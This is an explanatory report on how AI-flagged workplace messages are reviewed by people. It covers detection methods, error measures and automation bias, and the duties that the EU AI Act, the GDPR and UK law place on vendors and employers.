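# Human review of AI-flagged messages in workplace communications monitoring

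## How workplace messages are monitored and flagged

Workplace communications monitoring is the collection and checking of the emails, chats, calls and meeting transcripts that pass through an employer's systems. A large firm produces far more of these than anyone could read, so software checks them first and flags any that may break a rule. A human reviewer then either upholds the flag, because the message does seem to break a rule, or clears the message as harmless. According to the UK government's *Make Work Pay* (2026), a consultation paper on monitoring at work, many systems run on fairly simple rules and use no AI.

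### Who monitors, and why

Banks and brokers monitor messages because regulators require it. In the United States, FINRA, a private body under government oversight, regulates securities brokers. Its rule *3110. Supervision* requires members to have procedures for reviewing their correspondence with customers and their internal messages about the securities business. These reviews must pick up matters such as customers' complaints, their instructions and the handling of their money.

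Employers outside finance can mostly choose whether to monitor messages. In a 2025 survey of managers by the Chartered Management Institute, a British professional body, 53% supported monitoring what staff do on company devices. Personnel Today reported that supporters' most common reasons were preventing misuse of systems (56%) and protecting sensitive data (55%), while 42% cited compliance. Harassment is another common target. Microsoft's *Investigate and remediate Communication Compliance alerts*, a manual page for a product that monitors company email and Teams chat, lists threatening language, adult content and the sharing of confidential information alongside breaches of financial rules. Companies that fear an antitrust case search for signs of price-fixing.

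Customer-service operations check calls and chats to see whether the agent gave the right information, stayed polite and passed on any complaint. Some employers also run software over Slack and email to gauge the mood of whole teams, as *Employee listening* (Green, 2026) describes. This produces a trend line rather than individual messages for a reviewer to judge, so it is only marginally relevant to this report.

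### How common it is

Estimates of how common monitoring is vary widely, largely because surveys ask different people different questions. The broadest evidence for Europe comes from telephone interviews with 70,316 people in all 27 EU countries in late 2024 and early 2025. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) reports that employers monitor the calls or emails of 12% of workers. The share ranges from 6% in Finland and Sweden to 25% in Malta, and is 31% in banking. The true share may be higher, because workers could not report monitoring they didn't know about, and only about half said their employer had explicitly told them about it. But the question did not distinguish scanning what people write from logging how many calls they make.

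The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, asked more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries whether their firms use tools that monitor the content or tone of conversations, calls or emails. *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), a summary by TUAC, the body that represents trade unions at the OECD, reports that 55% of firms in the United States use them, compared with 6% in the European countries surveyed and 8% in Japan. Some of the gap may come from over-reporting by American managers, since more than three-quarters of them said their firms had at least ten of the fifteen tools the survey listed, but a gap this large is hard to explain by over-reporting alone.

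A third of British employers track what staff do online, according to a Chartered Management Institute survey described in *Monitoring your teams* (Waller, 2025). Personnel Today gives a figure of 35% for email monitoring. The UK government compares the one-in-three figure with one in five in 2023 and concludes that monitoring has grown. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the two surveys asked different groups. Personnel Today describes the 2023 figure as the 19% of employees who felt that an employer had monitored them, whereas the 2025 survey asked managers, who know more about what their firm has installed. The government also cites UK estimates that range from 20% to 85%.

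Walmart, Delta Air Lines, T-Mobile, Chevron and Starbucks have used software from the AI firm Aware to analyse employees' messages, according to CNBC reporting cited in Entrepreneur's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff Uses AI to Monitor Employee Conversations*.

### From capture to escalation

Suppose Dana, an adviser at an American brokerage, emails a customer: "You can't lose on this one. If it drops, I'll make up the difference myself." Below the signature, the firm's mail system adds its standard footer: "Past performance does not guarantee future results." Brokers may not promise to cover a customer's losses, so the email breaks a rule.

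The process starts with capture, when the firm's archive stores a copy of the email. Every later step depends on that copy. If Dana had made the promise over lunch or from a private phone, the firm would have had nothing to search. For this reason, Arroyave, who commented on a FINRA proposal after years of working with such systems, argued that capture matters more than AI review.

Software then compares the email with the firm's policies, each of which is a set of conditions such as "outgoing message to a customer that contains one of these phrases". Some firms search only a portion of their messages. The National Law Review describes keyword reviews outside finance in which a compliance team picks out higher-risk employees by role, region or past concerns, collects messages from a sample of them, and searches only those. Firms can also draw messages at random. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice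 07-59* (2007) lets brokers choose automated review, manual reading or a mixture. Behavox's *Your System is Not Enough*, a monitoring vendor's account of a later FINRA case, describes a brokerage where the chief compliance officer held a weekly review in 2013 that alternated between 100 random emails and those that matched a list of 24 search terms.

When an email meets a policy's conditions, the software flags it and places it in a reviewer's queue. The reviewer's view depends on the product. Microsoft's software highlights the matching words and groups the matching messages from a conversation, but leaves the other messages out of that group. By default, it also replaces usernames with pseudonyms. These protect the sender and may keep the reviewer from prejudging a colleague, but they also hide things the reviewer might want to know, such as whether the same person wrote a worrying email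 last month.

During review, a person reads the message and decides whether it breaks the rule. At a US brokerage, a licensed supervisor is responsible for this work, though other staff may do much of the reading. A careful reviewer would ignore the footer in Dana's email and uphold the flag because of the words "I'll make up the difference myself."

According to Microsoft's *Understand the Communication Compliance workflow*, a reviewer who upholds a flag can send the author a warning notice, delete the message, pass it to another reviewer, or open a case that brings in lawyers or other departments. A reviewer who thinks the software was wrong can report the message as misclassified, which closes the alert and sends the error to Microsoft as feedback. The product takes no action against anyone until a person has reviewed the message. If Dana's case were escalated, a compliance officer would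 probably read the rest of the correspondence with this customer, call the customer, and decide with the legal department on discipline and on whether the firm must tell its regulator. The firm also records who reviewed the email, when, and what followed.

### Lexicons, classifiers and language models

The software that flags Dana's email may be a lexicon, a classifier or a language model, and each tends to make different kinds of errors.

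A lexicon is a list of words, phrases and patterns that trigger a flag. It matches characters without regard to meaning. A lexicon containing "guarantee" flags Dana's email because of the footer, along with every other email that has the same footer, unless the firm sets the software to skip that text. Without the footer, the lexicon would miss Dana's email, because the promise itself contains no listed word. Lexicons therefore typically flag many harmless messages and miss breaches that are worded in unexpected ways. According to a National Law Review article, most matches in keyword reviews are false. The article argues for replacing keyword searches with AI, so its claim calls for some caution, although the footer example shows how easily false matches can become the majority.

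InvestmentNews' *SROs issue electronic-communications guidance* reported that regulators advised firms to keep their search terms current and confidential, warned that searches might miss encrypted or password-protected documents, and expected firms to be able to review messages in every language in which they do business. According to guidance relayed in Bond Case Briefs' *SEC OKs FINRA's New Supervisory Rules* (2014), FINRA holds each supervisor responsible for deficiencies in the criteria, even if the firm bought its lexicon.

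A classifier is a model trained on messages that people have already labelled, for example as threatening or not threatening. Training adjusts the model until its scores separate the two groups. The classifier then gives each new message a score, often between 0 and 1, and the software flags any message that scores above a threshold set by the employer or vendor. A lower threshold catches more real problems but also flags more harmless messages. Classifiers can make mistakes because they score messages by their resemblance to the training examples. "You'll kill them in that meeting tomorrow" shares vocabulary with threats and may score high, while "It would be a pity if your contract didn't come up for renewal" shares very little and may score low. Classifiers also perform poorly on kinds of message that were rare in their training examples, such as those containing a new team's slang.

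A language model, the technology behind chatbots, needs no list and often no labelled examples. The employer or vendor writes the rule in ordinary language and asks the model whether a message breaks it. A capable model would have little trouble with Dana's case, because it can connect "I'll make up the difference" with a rule against covering losses and ignore the footer. Dunham (2026), in *AI is learning to detect bullying bosses. Should you trust it?*, reports that vendors such as Smarsh and Global Relay now market such tools, which assess tone, context and recurring patterns across thousands of conversations.

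The typical error here comes from missing context outside the text. Christopher To, a management scholar at Rutgers University whom Dunham interviewed, pointed out that language that seems harsh may come from a manager setting a legitimate limit, or from two people who trust each other and are joking. He recommends using the output for triage and having humans review it. Language models can make that review harder because they can explain a wrong flag as fluently as a right one.

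Employers can combine the methods, for instance by having a language model sort the matches from a lexicon. This filters out many of the matches on footers, but it cannot recover messages the lexicon missed.

### Measuring right and wrong flags

Whatever the method, each message ends up in one of four groups. A flagged message either breaks a rule (a correct flag) or is harmless (a false flag). An unflagged message is either harmless and rightly ignored or a missed problem. The table sorts 100 invented messages into these groups.

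| | Breaks a rule | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4 (right flags) | 6 (false flags) | 10 |
| Not flagged | 1 (missed problem) | 89 (rightly ignored) | 90 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

Suppose monitoring software screens 100 messages, 5 of which break a rule, and flags 10 messages, 4 of them correctly. The base rate is the share of all messages that break a rule, which is 5%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, which is 4 out of 10, or 40%. Recall is the share of rule-breaking messages that the software flags, which is 4 out of 5, or 80%. Reviewers waste more of their reading when precision is low, and the software misses more violations when recall is low. In most mailboxes rule-breaking is surely much rarer than 5%, and the rarer it is, the lower the precision of the same software.

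Overall accuracy, the share of all messages that the software sorts correctly, is a poor guide to its performance. In the table it is 93%, but software that never flagged anything would score 95%. To advises employers to ask vendors for their false positive and false negative rates, preferably verified by an outside party, and to check results across protected groups. This is sound advice, but "false positive rate" needs to be defined. Statisticians normally mean the share of harmless messages that get flagged, which is 6 out of 95 here, or about 6%. A buyer may well take it to mean the share of flags that are false, which is 60%.

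Precision is also much easier to observe than recall. Reviewers read every flagged message, so their decisions give a running estimate of precision, provided those decisions are sound. Nobody reads the 90 unflagged messages unless the firm checks them separately, so the missed problem among them would otherwise go unnoticed. This is one reason the regulators' guidance suggested that firms might need to add random reviews to their word searches.

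A reviewer can also miss a problem that the software flagged. If the software flags four of five real problems and the reviewer wrongly clears one of those four, the software's recall is still 80%, but the employer acts on only three of the five problems, or 60%. Conversely, a reviewer who upholds a false flag can put an innocent employee under investigation.

One source of such mistakes is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when it is wrong or to overlook what it did not point out. A reviewer who upholds a doubtful flag because the system raised it shows the first form. Dana's email can lead to the second. The lexicon has flagged it, and the screen highlights "guarantee" in the footer. A reviewer who checks the highlighted word, recognises the standard disclaimer and clicks "clear" has relied on the software to show where to look, and never reads the promise four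 lines higher. Another reviewer might clear the same email because forty harmless footers in a row have made them distrust the flags, which is not automation bias. The first reviewer needs to read past the highlighting, while the second needs fewer harmless footers in the queue.

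## What the EU AI Act requires when messages are monitored

The reviewer who checked the highlighted "guarantee" in Dana's email and cleared it without reading further showed automation bias. The EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of this bias. The Act's first provisions have applied since February 2025, but this requirement starts on 2 December 2027 and covers only systems in the high-risk category. An employer therefore has to work out whether its monitoring software is an AI system under the Act, whether the Act bans the use, and whether the use is on the high-risk list.

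The Act places duties on the provider, which develops the system or markets it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it at work. In message monitoring, the provider is usually the vendor and the deployer is the employer. An employer that builds its own classifier is both. According to Mondaq's legal briefing *EU AI Act Article 50*, the Act covers deployers located in the EU wherever their provider is established. Dana's American brokerage would be covered if it opened an office in Frankfurt and scanned the messages of the staff there.

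### Whether a lexicon counts as AI

Article 3(1) of the Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that, among other things, "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or recommendations. Classifiers and language models plainly meet this definition because they learn from examples. A hand-written lexicon doesn't, because it infers nothing, and Recital 12, one of the Act's explanatory notes, excludes systems that only execute rules defined by people. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition of AI also place outside the Act a database query that finds every customer who bought a certain product last month. Searching for every email that contains "guarantee" is much the same.

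So a plain lexicon is most likely outside the Act, but not simply because people write its rules by hand. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, added a list of AI technologies that includes expert and knowledge-based systems, whose rules are also hand-written. An expert system chains its rules together to reach conclusions nobody entered, whereas a lexicon only matches listed words and phrases.

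The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) uses the term "AI system" for a tool that flags discriminatory wording in job advertisements using patterns and terms defined by human experts, which is close to a description of a lexicon. The label may just be loose drafting, since the example is about whether the tool takes part in recruitment (the Commission concludes that it does not). Still, the example could be a problem for an employer whose whole defence is that its tool is only a word list.

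The defence fails anyway once the firm adds a language model to sort the lexicon's matches, because the model is an AI system and its sorting decides which messages reach a reviewer. The European Commission also assesses AI systems that work together as if they were one system, so that nobody can avoid the high-risk rules by splitting a product into harmless-looking parts.

Firms therefore have an incentive to keep their old lexicons, which fall outside the Act's rules on human oversight, even though lexicons tend to raise the most false flags and so depend most on the reviewer.

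### Inferring emotions at work

Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban took effect in February 2025 (European Commission, *AI Act* overview page). Fines for breaking it can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Legal 500's practitioners' note *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Human review does not make a banned system lawful, because if a system falls under both the ban and the high-risk list, the ban applies whatever safeguards the provider or deployer has put in place.

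It is less clear whether the ban covers written messages. Its wording doesn't mention any particular kind of data, but the Act elsewhere defines an emotion recognition system as one that uses biometric data, meaning physical or behavioural traits such as the face or voice. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices apply that limit to the workplace ban as well, and Mondaq describes the ban in the same way. On this reading, the ban covers software that detects anger in an employee's voice but not software that detects it in the words of a Slack message. The guidelines count typing rhythm as biometric, so the ban would also cover a tool that inferred stress from the way someone types.

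Excluding text analysis from the ban on inferring emotions at work makes more sense as a reading of the Act's definition than as protection for workers, since an employee wrongly labeled hostile is no better off because the software analyzed their words instead of their voice. A court could also apply the ban's broader wording literally. For now, tools that gauge a team's mood from its chats appear to be lawful under this article. A harassment classifier is even less likely to fall under the ban if it judges whether a message is threatening without inferring what the sender felt.

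### When monitoring is high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. Point 4(b) covers systems used to make decisions about the terms of a working relationship, promotion or dismissal, to assign tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, or to monitor and evaluate people's performance and behaviour at work. The last of these is usually the one relevant to message monitoring.

The most detailed reading of point 4(b) is in the Commission's draft guidelines of 19 May 2026. Legal 500 reported on 20 November that the consultation had closed in July and that the Commission had not adopted a final version. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

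In the draft, a system's class does not depend on whether a person makes every decision, though vendors like to stress that one does. The European Commission reasons that a human reviewer does not change what the system is for, and that the law requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so such oversight cannot also exempt a system from that category. By the same logic, a system makes promotion or dismissal decisions in the sense of point 4(b) even when a manager formally takes them but relies significantly on its output.

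The draft's interpretation of monitoring is broad. The Act refers to systems that "monitor and evaluate", but the Commission considers either one enough if it is systematic, even if it doesn't affect pay or hours. Behaviour includes whether someone follows workplace rules or might fail to follow them, with "employee risk profiling" as the example. It also includes responsiveness to clients, patterns of interaction with colleagues and engagement with trade unions. On its own, this interpretation would make nearly all AI monitoring of staff messages high-risk, because nearly every flag concerns a workplace rule.

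The Commission then narrows the scope of point 4(b) considerably. It excludes systems that employers deploy exclusively to meet an external legal obligation, provided they do not also use them to judge staff. Its example is transaction logging under market-abuse rules, which exist to stop insider dealing and price manipulation. It also excludes systems used purely for medical or safety reasons, or purely to protect property and company assets. Software that supports workers in their tasks is excluded too, if it alerts only the worker and does not press for more output. None of these exclusions appears in the wording of point 4(b), so they depend on the Commission's interpretation.

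In the Commission's draft, a system's class depends on its intended purpose, which the provider sets through its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation, but the exclusion for legal obligations depends on what the employer does with the system. Microsoft's product, for instance, covers threatening language as well as financial rules. A bank might switch on only the financial policies, yet the product's intended purpose would still include judging how staff behave towards each other. The Commission does not explain whether the intended purpose or the bank's use prevails. A vendor that sells market-abuse detection as a separate product has a simpler case, as long as its marketing matches. The Commission considers a line in the terms of service excluding high-risk uses insufficient where the provider's examples or product positioning promote them.

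### The exemption for minor tasks

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system that is on the high-risk list but plays only a minor part. The system must do at least one of the following: perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already completed, detect patterns in past human decisions without replacing them, or carry out a preparatory task. The provider makes this assessment itself but, according to Legal 500, must document it before marketing the system and must also register the system.

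The European Commission's draft leaves vendors little room to argue that flagging is a preparatory task because the software only sorts messages and the reviewer judges them. The Commission does not treat software as narrowly procedural if it scores its inputs or labels them more or less useful for the human assessment. A preparatory system may supply general information, such as the relevant legal provisions, but may not evaluate the particular case. A flag evaluates the particular case because it singles out one message as a likely breach, and messages without a flag may never be read.

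The Commission's examples of exempt systems include software that compiles monthly attendance records into reports for managers. One reason it gives is that the software does not score, recommend or "flag employees".

A system on the high-risk list can never use the exemption if it profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate personal aspects such as performance at work, reliability or behaviour. A vendor could plausibly argue that a filter that spots a customer's account number in an outgoing email evaluates messages, not people. The draft offers some support, because in it the Commission decides that customs software rating the risk of shipments does not profile anyone, as it assesses consignments. That argument no longer works once the software counts flags per sender or compares one employee's language with that of colleagues, and tools that look for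 recurring patterns across thousands of conversations can easily do both.

### Five cases

The table applies the draft to five common uses, assuming in each case that the software is AI and not a plain lexicon.

| Use | Class under the draft | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Market-abuse flags, used only for that legal duty | Probably not high-risk | No use of the flags to judge staff in general |
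| The same flags, reused in appraisals | High-risk | The employer now evaluates performance or behaviour |
| Harassment classifier on staff chat | High-risk | It monitors conduct towards colleagues |
| Warning that only the sender sees | Not high-risk | Nobody else in the firm learns of the warning |
| Call scoring: agents | High-risk; banned if it infers agents' emotions from their voices | What the software measures, and from what |
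| Call scoring: customers | Outside point 4(b), but high-risk if it infers emotions from voice | Whether it analyses voices or only words |

The exclusion is less secure for market-abuse surveillance than it looks, because the Commission's example is the logging of transactions. A log only records trades, while a flag on a trader's chat message casts suspicion on that trader. Upheld flags also often lead to discipline. If disciplining the trader counted as an employment purpose, hardly any market-abuse surveillance could qualify for the exclusion, so the more sensible reading is that a firm may act on a breach it was legally required to look for and still qualify. The draft does not address this. A firm that wants to rely on the exclusion should at least be able to show where it sends its flags.

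Reusing the flags for another purpose is the easiest way to lose it. If Dana's manager, preparing the year-end review, asks compliance how many times the software flagged Dana and marks Dana down for the number, the system is being used to evaluate an employee. The number is also a poor measure, because an adviser who emails many customers gets more false flags from email footers than one who rarely writes.

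Under Article 25, an employer that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk also takes on the duties of a provider, including the technical documentation. Since the European Parliament and Council strengthened this article in 2026, the original vendor must give the employer the information and technical access it needs, including known limitations and failure modes. The vendor has no such duty if it clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one, and vendors are likely to put this in their contracts. An employer whose compliance team sends a spreadsheet to human resources could then have to meet a provider's duties without the vendor's help.

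An employer running a harassment classifier might claim an exclusion because it has a legal duty to protect staff or because the tool serves safety. Each exclusion applies only if that is the tool's sole purpose. An upheld harassment flag normally leads to a disciplinary process against the author of the message, and the Commission lists interaction with colleagues among the behaviour covered by point 4(b). The classifier is therefore probably high-risk, and treating it as high-risk is the safer choice.

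Unlike everything else in this report, a warning to the sender involves no reviewer. Before the email is sent, a box warns that it contains account numbers and gives the option to send it anyway. The Commission's example is automated flagging that stops information going to the wrong recipient. Such warnings may prevent honest mistakes without adding to anyone's queue, but they are unlikely to stop someone who means to break the rule. If the software also reports everyone who clicked "send anyway" to compliance, the exclusion no longer applies.

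Call scoring is classified differently for the agent and the customer. For the agent, the Commission counts feedback scores, assessments and rankings as performance evaluation when they feed into employee files. Point 4(b) does not protect the customer, who has no working relationship with the firm. But software that infers a caller's mood from their voice is emotion recognition, which Annex III lists separately in point 1(c), and the firm must tell callers about it. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* gives a customer-service line as an example of this notice duty, which has applied since 2 August 2026. The two sides are hard to separate in practice. For example, a system that detects an angry caller and credits the agent with calming them down uses the customer's emotions to evaluate the agent. That probably does not break the ban, because the software infers nothing about the agent's own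 feelings, but it is high-risk under both points.

### Risk profiling or protecting assets?

Some security software scores how likely each employee is to leak documents, based partly on their messages. The Commission's draft supports arguments both for and against including such a tool in point 4(b). It gives "employee risk profiling" as an example of evaluating behaviour, which point 4(b) covers. But it also excludes systems that purely protect company assets, and an employer would say it bought the tool for that purpose.

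The two passages can be reconciled by reading the first as explaining what counts as behaviour and the second as removing some purposes from that category. A risk score used solely to prevent leaks would then fall outside it. But almost any employer could describe its risk profiling as asset protection, so on this reading the Commission's example would cover almost nothing.

A better test is whether the software evaluates a person. A filter that stops any email containing a client list, whoever sends it, protects an asset, whereas a system that builds up a score for a named employee evaluates that employee, even if the employer's motive is to protect its files. This test follows the distinction the European Commission draws between rating shipments and rating people when it defines profiling, although the Commission does not apply that distinction here. The test also fits the condition that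 asset protection be the system's only purpose, because an employee's score is available to anyone who later decides on their promotion, access rights or redundancy, and the employer would struggle to show that it never influenced those decisions.

Many message-monitoring tools fall between these two cases. They flag single messages, but a reviewer who opens one may be able to see how often the same sender appears. Hiding names by default, as Microsoft's software does, strengthens an employer's claim that it is monitoring messages rather than individuals, but does not settle the question, because someone has to learn the name once a flag is upheld. Until the final guidelines clarify this, employers would be prudent to treat any tool that ranks or scores individuals as high-risk.

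### What the vendor must make possible

Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider either builds the necessary measures into the product or identifies measures for the deployer to put in place. Article 14(4) names five things the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Applied to a reviewer's desk, they mean roughly the following:

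- (a) Understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong. Reviewers need to know which messages the classifier handles badly. They should also be able to see that flags doubled overnight because someone changed the standard email footer.
- (b) Stay aware of automation bias, which the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, describes as "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". At the least, the vendor should explain that highlighting shows what the software matched and not where the problem is.
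- (c) Interpret the output correctly. A score of 0.8 is not an 80% chance of a breach unless the vendor has checked that about eight in ten messages with that score really are breaches.
- (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output. Clearing a flag should take no more effort than upholding it. A form that demands a written reason only from reviewers who clear would push them towards agreement.
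- (e) Intervene or stop the system. For message monitoring this could mean pausing a faulty policy. A bank with a legal duty to monitor would need something to fall back on, such as random sampling, so the power probably belongs with a supervisor whom reviewers can reach quickly.

Article 14's five requirements concern what the software makes possible, so a system can meet them all even if its reviewers clear each message in two seconds. The article sets no minimum time per message, no limit on queue length and no acceptable error rate. Its rule that two people must confirm a result applies only to remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places.

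Technical standards might have filled in some of this, but few exist. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies have published only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and are still developing the rest. The *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, the Spanish AI supervisor, covers Article 14 specifically, but it is guidance from a national authority.

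The provision on automation bias is the weakest of the five. The journal article *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that a duty to enable awareness is hard to enforce, and that the Act concentrates on providers and so does not properly address design and context as causes of the bias. In message review, an inspector could check whether a warning exists, but could hardly show that a particular reviewer had stopped being aware of the bias. The employer, not the vendor, also controls some of the most likely causes, such as the length of the queue or a target for flags per hour.

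Vendors of message-monitoring software will mostly certify their own compliance. Among the uses in Annex III, outside assessment bodies currently have a role only for biometric systems.

### What the employer must do

Under Article 26, the employer, as deployer, must use the system according to the provider's instructions and assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The competence needed depends on the messages. Someone reviewing traders' chats needs to understand their jokes and abbreviations in every language the desk uses. Authority means that a junior reviewer can uphold a flag on a director's message, or clear one that the head of compliance wants upheld, without either person's consent. Support can reasonably include enough time to read the message, although the Act does not mention time, and Article 26 leaves employers free to organise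 their own resources.

The employer must also monitor how the system performs, a duty that financial firms can meet by following the governance rules that already apply to them. An employer that has reason to think the system poses a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. It must also keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months. These logs record what the software did, such as the time, policy and score it might store for a flag. They don't have to include the reviewer's reasons for upholding the flag, so a firm that wants to check its reviewers later has to keep those reasons separately.

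Before using a high-risk system at work, the employer must tell the affected workers and their representatives, but this duty does not require consent or negotiation. Many employers that monitor calls or emails do not explicitly tell their staff now, so this would be a change for them.

Two provisions apply even to systems that are not high-risk. Article 4 requires providers and deployers of any AI system to support the AI literacy of the staff who work with it, including reviewers, but the European Parliament and Council softened it in 2026 so that no employer has to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. They also added Article 4a, which allows deployers, under strict conditions, to process sensitive data such as ethnic origin where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. An employer that suspects its classifier flags one group's way of writing more often than another's could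 use this provision to check, but is not obliged to.

### The person whose message it was

The Act gives limited rights to an employee whose message the system flags. Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system listed in Annex III if it makes or helps make decisions about them. A general notice would probably meet this requirement. The Act doesn't require anyone to tell the employee that the software flagged a particular email, or that a reviewer cleared it.

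Article 86 is stronger but applies later in the process. It covers people who face a decision that the deployer based on a high-risk system's output and that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. If they think the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Dismissal after an upheld flag would surely qualify, even if several people took part in the decision, but an informal talk with a manager probably would not.

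If the employer's only record is a click on "uphold" and a time stamp, it cannot explain how much of the decision came from the software and how much from the reviewer's own reading. One or two sentences written by the reviewer at the time would be enough in most cases. Article 86 gives a right to an explanation, but it does not entitle anyone to a second review or to have the decision reversed.

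### When the duties start

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, mainly because standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendment did not change the wording of Articles 5(1)(f), 6(3), 14, 26 and 86, or of Annex III. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules and has formally applied since August 2026. It probably has little practical effect yet, because the provisions that make a system high-risk do not apply until December 2027.

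Many monitoring products may remain exempt for much longer. Under Article 111(2), the Act covers high-risk systems already on the market before the start date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The test applies to the type and model of the system, not to each customer's copy. A vendor that lawfully sold one unit in 2026 could therefore still sell the same model to new customers in 2029 without meeting the requirements. The article refers to operators, a term that in the Act includes deployers, so employers using the old model would apparently be exempt from Article 26 as well. Public authorities lose this exemption on 2 August 2030. The ban on inferring emotions applies to both old and new systems.

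How much this matters depends on what counts as a significant change in design. Replacing a classifier with a language model would surely count. It is unclear whether a routine update to the language model would, and tools built on such models change often. Firms that buy monitoring software in 2027 should ask the vendor whether it intends to comply or to rely on the transitional rule, because the product may look the same either way.

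### Product safety and power at work

The Act regulates monitoring software much as the EU regulates machinery or toys. The maker assesses the risks, documents the design and declares that the product conforms. Critics from labour law object that this suits a workplace poorly because employees, unlike ordinary buyers, cannot choose another product if they distrust the software that scans their messages. The employer who buys the software also sets the threshold, hires the reviewers and decides what happens after an upheld flag. The Commission itself cites the structural imbalance of power between employers and workers as a reason for putting employment systems on the high-risk list. Yet most of the resulting duties concern the quality of the product, and workers themselves mainly receive information.

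The criticism is strongest where the employer's choices determine whether review works. Articles 14 and 26 do not stop a firm from letting managers review flags on their own teams, or give workers' representatives a say in how many messages each reviewer handles. The product approach still has some merit, because employment law does not normally reach the vendor, while the Act requires the vendor to document how accurate its system is and where it fails. An employer or a court could use that information. The Act also leaves EU countries free to keep or adopt rules more favourable to workers, so what an employee can do about a wrongly upheld flag will depend largely on national employment law and on data protection law.

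## Other laws on human review: data protection, employment and finance

Suppose Dana has moved to the brokerage's new Frankfurt office. The software flags one of Dana's emails, a reviewer upholds the flag within seconds, and the firm dismisses Dana. Under European data protection law, Dana has a much better chance of contesting the dismissal if the reviewer's check was a formality. If the reviewer had cleared the email just as quickly, Dana would have no complaint, but a customer or financial regulator might. Data protection and employment law mostly protect senders when reviewers uphold flags too easily, while financial rules mostly protect customers and markets when reviewers clear them too easily. A firm can therefore comply with one of these laws and break another with the same review.

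### Decisions based solely on automated processing

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A flag on its own rarely has such effects, because if a reviewer clears the message, little happens to the sender beyond a colleague having read it. A dismissal does have such effects, and the same distinction applies to the AI Act's right to an explanation. An employer may fully automate such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Regulators doubt that employees can consent freely to something their employer wants. If the employer relies on the contract or on consent, the employee can still demand human intervention, give their own view and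 contest the decision.

Read literally, the word "solely" would let an employer avoid Article 22 by having someone uphold every flag without reviewing it. The EU's national data protection authorities rejected this reading in joint guidelines that they revised in 2018. They expect meaningful oversight, rather than a token gesture, by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. The guidelines don't bind courts. For Dana's email, "all the relevant data" must mean at least the whole email, and probably the earlier correspondence with the customer too, so a reviewer who looked only at the highlighted word would not meet the standard.

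In 2023 the EU Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A woman whom a lender had turned down asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, and SCHUFA gave her only general information. In the litigation that followed, it argued that it merely supplied scores while lenders made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned partly that applicants could otherwise get an explanation from neither, because the lender would not know how the score arose and SCHUFA would not have made the decision.

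If a personnel department dismisses nearly everyone whose messages a classifier scores above 0.9, the score itself may count as the decision under the Court's reasoning, even if a manager signs each dismissal. The argument is somewhat weaker inside a single firm, because the employer controls both the software and the dismissal, so the employee isn't left unprotected by a split in responsibility. But the Court gave "decision" a broad meaning, and it relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Judges will probably ask employers how often their reviewers depart from the software. A high rate of agreement is ambiguous evidence, since it can result from either accurate software or careless reviewers.

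The most useful case for employers concerns drivers whose accounts Uber closed for alleged fraud after its software detected irregularities. Uber maintained that specialist staff had investigated and that two of them had to agree before anyone lost access. A lower court in Amsterdam accepted this in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in April 2023 that the human contribution was not much more than a purely symbolic act. Uber had not shown that anyone spoke to the drivers first, and it had not explained what qualifications and knowledge its staff had for the task.

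Uber lost largely because of what it failed to prove. The judges did not measure how long the staff spent on each case or how often they disagreed with the software, so a company with the same process and better records might have won. Still, the ruling is bad for firms that treat a second signature as sufficient, because a second reviewer adds little if both reviewers follow the software. Reviewers of messages don't normally contact the sender before upholding a flag. That seems harmless when upholding only opens an investigation in which someone will hear the sender's side, but it is much riskier when the personnel department treats the upheld flag as a finding.

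### The British version

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU and has since loosened it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection provisions took effect in February 2026, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The Act does not define "meaningful" any further, but ministers can do so by regulation.

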